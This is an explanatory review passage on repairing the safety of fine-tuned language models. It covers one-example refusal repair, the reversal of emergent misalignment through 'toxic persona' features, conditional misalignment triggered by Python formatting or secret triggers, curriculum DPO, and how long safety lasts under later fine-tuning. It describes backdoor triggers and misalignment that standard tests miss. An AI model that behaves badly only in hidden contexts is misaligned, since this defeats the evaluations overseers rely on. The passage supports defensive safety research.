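Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, damaged chat models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then trained each model on a single example in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the model declines. The repair used ten passes of SFT and no rejected response. The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful requests that each model answered.

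| Model | Before damage | After damage | After one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The number of harmful training examples hardly affected the result. With 1,000 instead of 100, the repaired models answered 0.0%, 17.0% and 10.6% of the requests. The repair also preserved skills from fine-tuning. A Llama model trained on school maths mixed with 100 harmful examples scored 84.7% in maths both before and after the repair. On a smaller Llama model, the repair took a minute or two of computing time, and it didn't need a set of preference pairs like the one SOMF uses.

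Two harder tests gave similar results. In one, the damaging data taught the Llama model to comply whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. The repair cut the attack success rate on those prompts from 92.7% to 0.0%. In the other, the damaging data included a harmful answer to the same question that the repair later used, and the attack success rate still fell from 95.8% to 0.0%. Adding more safety examples barely improved safety and noticeably reduced task performance.

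#### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the result through gradients. For each layer, the gradient is a matrix of the weight changes that would alter the loss fastest. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate directions with strengths $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and the share contained in the strongest $k$ directions is

$$\mathrm{CER}(k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

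The 20 strongest directions contained 86% to 95% of the gradient from a refusal example in the four models tested. The researchers compared the directions from one example with those from the average gradient of a whole safety set. Three general refusals scored between 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). They conclude that different refusals change the weights in nearly the same way, roughly opposite to the change from harmful training, so one example provides most of the correction that a full set would.

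The concentration in a few directions is weaker evidence than it looks. If $h_t$ is a layer's input at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the error signal at its output, the gradient for an example with $T$ tokens is

$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t h_t^{\top}.$$

Each term adds at most one direction, so a short example can't have more directions than tokens, whether or not it contains a refusal. The overlap score also needs a comparison with harmless examples, because the average gradient of a large set covers many directions and might overlap with unrelated text too.

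A direct change to the weights is better evidence. When the researchers added only the 20 strongest directions of the safety gradient to damaged models, safety returned to about its earlier level. A small change can therefore restore refusals. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of training steps depends on how many directions matter, not on the model's size. But the theorem describes how fast the loss falls on the repair example, not whether the model will refuse other requests.

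#### The choice of example still mattered

The content of the example affected the result even though the amount of data did not. Zhang and colleagues started with a damaged Llama-2-7B model that answered 95.2% of harmful requests. They repaired it with one example at a time from 11 harm categories and with three general refusals.

| Repair example | Harmful requests answered afterwards |
|---|---|
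| Three general refusals | 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3% |
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud | 3.0% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Economic harm | 12.4% |
| Financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

Even the malware example removed more than four fifths of the harmful answers, and the average harmful answer rate across all 11 categories was 7.4%. But the rates ranged from 0.6% to 16.4%, which is too large a spread to come from the sampling of test requests alone, so the examples were not equally effective. The general examples may work best because they ask about harm in broad terms, which makes the refusal less specific to one topic. With only one example per category, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the topic from that of the wording.

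A search procedure chose the main repair example from 256 candidates. If $\pi_0$ is the original aligned model, $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ the damaged one and $\pi_w$ the model after training on the selected example, the search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x),\pi_w(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{task}}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ft}}(\cdot\mid x),\pi_w(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

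plus a small penalty on the selection. The first term favours an example that makes the model respond to harmful prompts as it originally did, and the second favours one that leaves its task answers unchanged. This search needs the original model and the harmful and task data from the fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service would have all of them, but someone repairing a model from an unknown source might not. That person could still try the published example, which worked on several models.

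The researchers also ran the procedure on 10,000 samples from each of three public datasets. From HH-RLHF, it selected a prompt asking the model to say something bad, with the response "I don't understand what you're asking for." Training on this exchange reduced the Llama-3.1 model's attack success rate to 0.0% and Mistral's to 19.6%. The response expresses confusion and gives no safety reason, so the repair seems to have made the models use their existing knowledge of what is harmful rather than teaching it to them.

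#### What the repair relies on

Before the damage, all the models in these experiments refused most harmful requests, although Mistral answered nearly a quarter of them. The results therefore fit Guo and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal can survive fine-tuning. Teaching refusal to a base model takes far more data. Hsiung and colleagues trained a Llama-2-7B base model on general chat data with different numbers of safety examples. On the same benchmark of harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers 63.3% of the time with no safety examples, 21.7% with 1,000 randomly chosen ones, and 3.3% with all 7,774. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain why one study needed thousands of examples and the other needed a single example.

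The experiments also leave over-refusal largely untested. Scores on maths, database queries, dialogue summaries and general knowledge stayed almost unchanged, so the repaired models did not refuse everything. But these tasks contain few requests that sound dangerous, and the study used no over-refusal benchmark such as XSTest. Over-refusal may still be a problem, because all three models in the first table refused more after the repair than before the damage, and when the researchers added the safety directions at more than 1.2 times the normal strength, the model rejected many harmless requests.

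The main tests used direct harmful requests in chat, so a repaired model that passes them could still fail when using tools, a problem that chat-style safety training can miss. The candidate examples also cover the same 11 categories as the test set, although the prompts do not overlap. The experiments therefore show that one example restores much of the refusal behaviour, but not that it restores the original model's judgement on borderline or unfamiliar requests.

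### Small repairs for emergent misalignment

A small amount of data can also reverse emergent misalignment, the broad malicious behaviour that appears after training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or unethical answers to unrelated questions.

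Training on correct code nearly eliminated those answers after 35 steps with four examples each. Only 0.1% remained, a single ambiguous answer. The paper reports 120 examples, although 35 steps of four make 140. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to the code that caused the misalignment.

The model repaired with correct code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the damaged domain reverses more of the original training, while data from another domain mainly suppresses its wider effects. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The researchers warn that their results do not show that light fine-tuning can repair every kind of misalignment.

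Their explanation resembles the one for repair with a single refusal. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after the damage. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds strongly to text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the damaged models.

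*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Adjusting individual features returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers and made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. These results make it more plausible that broad damage can have a compact cause. But the features describe a model's internal activity while it runs, whereas the gradient experiments describe changes to its weights, so the two sets of results do not identify the same mechanism.

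#### Testing the repair in the context of the damage

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether such repairs hold when a prompt resembles the data that caused the damage. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chat examples. They asked each model eight open questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

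After 10,000 chat examples, almost no misaligned answers remained under normal conditions. With the Python instruction, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the normal rate, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. That is only about ten of the 2,400 answers collected across three training runs, and most of them were to two of the eight questions. The same pattern appeared with Alpaca as the repair data and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

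The difference between contexts was much larger when a single round of training mixed harmful and harmless data. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code, so a standard test, which omits the instruction, would have missed nearly all of the misalignment.

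This damage differs from a general loss of refusals, and the repair data consisted of ordinary chats instead of safety preference pairs. The secret-trigger test in *Safety at One Shot* is closer to realignment, and one refusal removed the behaviour on Llama. On Mistral and Qwen, it lowered the rate on prompts with the trigger to 18.2% and 10.6%, both below the models' original rates on ordinary prompts. Repairs can therefore work in the context of the damage, but checking whether they did requires testing in that context. For example, a developer repairing a model that was fine-tuned on medical forms should put some of the harmful test requests in the same forms.

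### Teaching easy pairs first

How much a fixed set of preference pairs teaches can also depend on the order in which the model sees them. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three models whose safeguards other developers had removed, so the models had to relearn refusal. Their method, Staged-Competence, starts by having the untrained model answer each prompt. If $\hat y$ is that answer and $e(\cdot)$ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, the score of a pair is

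$$s=\cos\big(e(\hat y),e(y_w)\big)-\cos\big(e(\hat y),e(y_l)\big).$$

A high score means that the model's own answer is closer to the safe response than to the unsafe one, so the pair counts as easy. The method sorts the pairs from easy to hard and divides them into three equal groups, with one stage of DPO training for each group. Within a stage, the share of the group available for training grows as

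$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2},$$

where $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the number of steps in the stage, and $c_0=0.01$. After a quarter of the stage, the model can train on the easier half of the group. After each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model, so the implicit rewards start again from zero.

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three models and three benchmarks. The benchmark prompts differed so much from the training prompts that a simple classifier could separate the two almost perfectly.

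| Training method | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, random order | 23.5 |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3 |
| Three stages, random order within each | 19.1 |
| One stage, with the pool growing from easy to hard | 13.9 |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9 |

Staged-Competence reduced harmful answers by 13.6 percentage points compared with ordinary DPO. It also lowered the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. General knowledge scores dropped by one to three points.

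Order accounts for only part of the gain. A growing pool also repeats the easy pairs more often, and updating the reference model lets each stage move the model further from its starting point. The single-stage version with a growing pool did much better than a fixed easy-to-hard order, so repeating easy pairs may matter more than seeing each pair in sequence.

The method also depends on correct labels. A model without safeguards usually complies, so its answer tends to resemble the unsafe response. A pair with a reversed label would therefore look easy, and the model would train on it early and often. Kumar and colleagues used their filtered PiKacHHU pairs, so they did not test this risk.

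#### Less data and thinly covered harms

The researchers also trained two of the models on random subsets of the pairs, keeping the same mix of difficulty. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers on the three benchmarks.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| Staged-Competence, 50% of pairs | 12.3 | 46.0 |
| Staged-Competence, 75% of pairs | 10.3 | 16.1 |
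| Staged-Competence, all pairs | 11.4 | 4.0 |

With 75% of the pairs, the new method was safer than ordinary DPO with all of them. With half the pairs, it was still safer than ordinary DPO on Llama but much less safe on Qwen. Each figure comes from one training run, and Qwen's results varied considerably between runs in the main experiment. Even so, Qwen needed thousands of pairs to relearn refusal, while the damaged chat models needed only one example. The training methods also differed, so this difference can't be attributed to the missing safeguards alone.

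The study also offers some evidence on coverage. Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. After ordinary DPO, 29.7% of answers in these categories were harmful, compared with 16.5% in the better covered ones. After Staged-Competence, the rates were 7.5% and 4.4%. As the paper emphasises, the thinly covered categories improved more in percentage points, but harmful answers fell by about three quarters in both groups, so the method did not close the relative gap between them.

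The gap does not prove that thin coverage caused the failures, because some categories may be harder to learn than others. Requests about child sexual abuse made up only 0.9% of the training prompts, yet the models gave no harmful answers to them in the test. Political campaigning made up a larger share, 1.7%, but ordinary DPO left 43.5% of answers in that category harmful.

### Safety data and later fine-tuning

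A company may fine-tune a model again after restoring its safety. Hsiung and colleagues studied how the choice of safety data affects how much safety survives later fine-tuning, although they studied initial alignment rather than realignment. They trained Llama-2 base models on general chat data mixed with refusals of harmful prompts from BeaverTails, then fine-tuned each model on one of four other datasets.

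For each dataset, the researchers selected the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples closest to it in the model's internal representations, and the same number farthest from it. The table shows the percentage of Llama-2-7B's answers that were harmful when no defence was added during the later training.

| Later training | No safety data | 1,000 close | 1,000 distant | 5,000 close | 5,000 distant | All 7,774 |
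|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 63.3 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 100 list-style examples | 79.0 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| Alpaca | 55.3 | 48.3 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| Dialogue summaries | 55.7 | 55.0 | 47.7 | 39.0 | 35.7 | 29.7 |

The distant examples gave better protection in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the set of 5,000 examples followed by harmful training. Most of the differences are small, and each rate has a sampling error of nearly three points, so their consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single difference. In tests on four models from the Llama-2 and Gemma-2 families, the distant set did better in 31 of the 32 comparisons that had no added defences.

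In the headline result, a Llama-2-13B model trained on 5,000 close safety examples gave harmful answers 80.33% of the time after further training on dialogue summaries, compared with 70.00% for a model trained on the distant set. But the models trained on close sets were already less safe before any further training, giving harmful answers 16.67% of the time on average, compared with 10.33% for those trained on distant sets. Part of the final gap may therefore reflect weaker initial safety rather than faster loss. The 7-billion-parameter models are a better test of durability because they started almost equally safe, and their gaps were smaller.

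The amount of safety data usually mattered more than its similarity to the later task. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama-2-13B gave 53.33% harmful answers with the full safety set, which includes all the close examples, compared with 70.00% with the distant set of 5,000. Developers should therefore not discard safety examples just because they resemble a customer's data, though similarity could help in choosing examples when the number is limited.

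Hsiung and colleagues suggest that later training on similar data activates the same parts of the model and so overwrites the weights that support refusal. To check this, they measured safety during training on 100 harmful examples. After five steps, the rate of harmful answers had risen from about 21% to 73.3% for the close set and 70.3% for the distant set. Safety fell slightly faster with the close set, as the explanation predicts, but most of the protection was lost within those five steps in both cases.

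#### What the theory predicts

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse a related case, in which a developer mixes safety data into the task data during fine-tuning. The model minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the safety loss. The theory bounds the performance lost on the task by

$$G_f\le\lambda\sum_{x\in S\cap F}\hat D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x),\mu_f(x)\big).$$

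Here $S$ and $F$ are the prompts in the safety data and the task data, $\hat D(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in the safety data, and $\hat\mu(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ are the distributions of answers that the two datasets train the model to give. The sum counts only prompts that occur in both datasets, so the bound is zero if they share none. The two goals conflict if, for example, a clinic's data trains a model to fill in sick notes on request and the safety data trains it to refuse.

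A second result is that when other safety data replaces an unpublished original set, the bound on lost safety shrinks as the substitute's prompts and answers become more like the originals. Fang and colleagues divide generated safety data into prompts and answers in the same way.

The theory is consistent with the idea that overlap creates conflict, but it does not directly predict the results on durability. The bound with the overlap term limits how much task performance is lost, not how much safety is lost, and it assumes that the model can learn each dataset's answers exactly. It also treats two nearly identical prompts as unrelated, whereas real models carry behaviour from one to the other. Chen and colleagues tested their predictions with general instruction datasets in place of safety data, so their experiments do not measure refusals of harmful requests.

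#### Repairing past damage and preparing for more

Repairing a model's safety and making the repair last may require different data. In the work on emergent misalignment, correct examples from the damaged domain reversed more of the harm than examples from other domains. Hsiung and colleagues found that safety training lasted longer when its data was less similar to the next fine-tuning task. A company that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on the same kind of data might therefore need examples similar to that data to repair the last round of damage, and dissimilar ones to prepare for the next round. No experiment has yet tested that combination.

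The experiments with one refusal measured safety after the repair, but not after another round of fine-tuning. Researchers could test durability directly by repairing one copy of a damaged model with one example and another copy with a large, varied set, then fine-tuning both on a new harmless task and comparing their safety. Even if the small repair wore off sooner, a company that controls every round of training could repeat it after each one. A developer who publishes the model's weights can't rely on that, because later users may fine-tune the model without repairing it.
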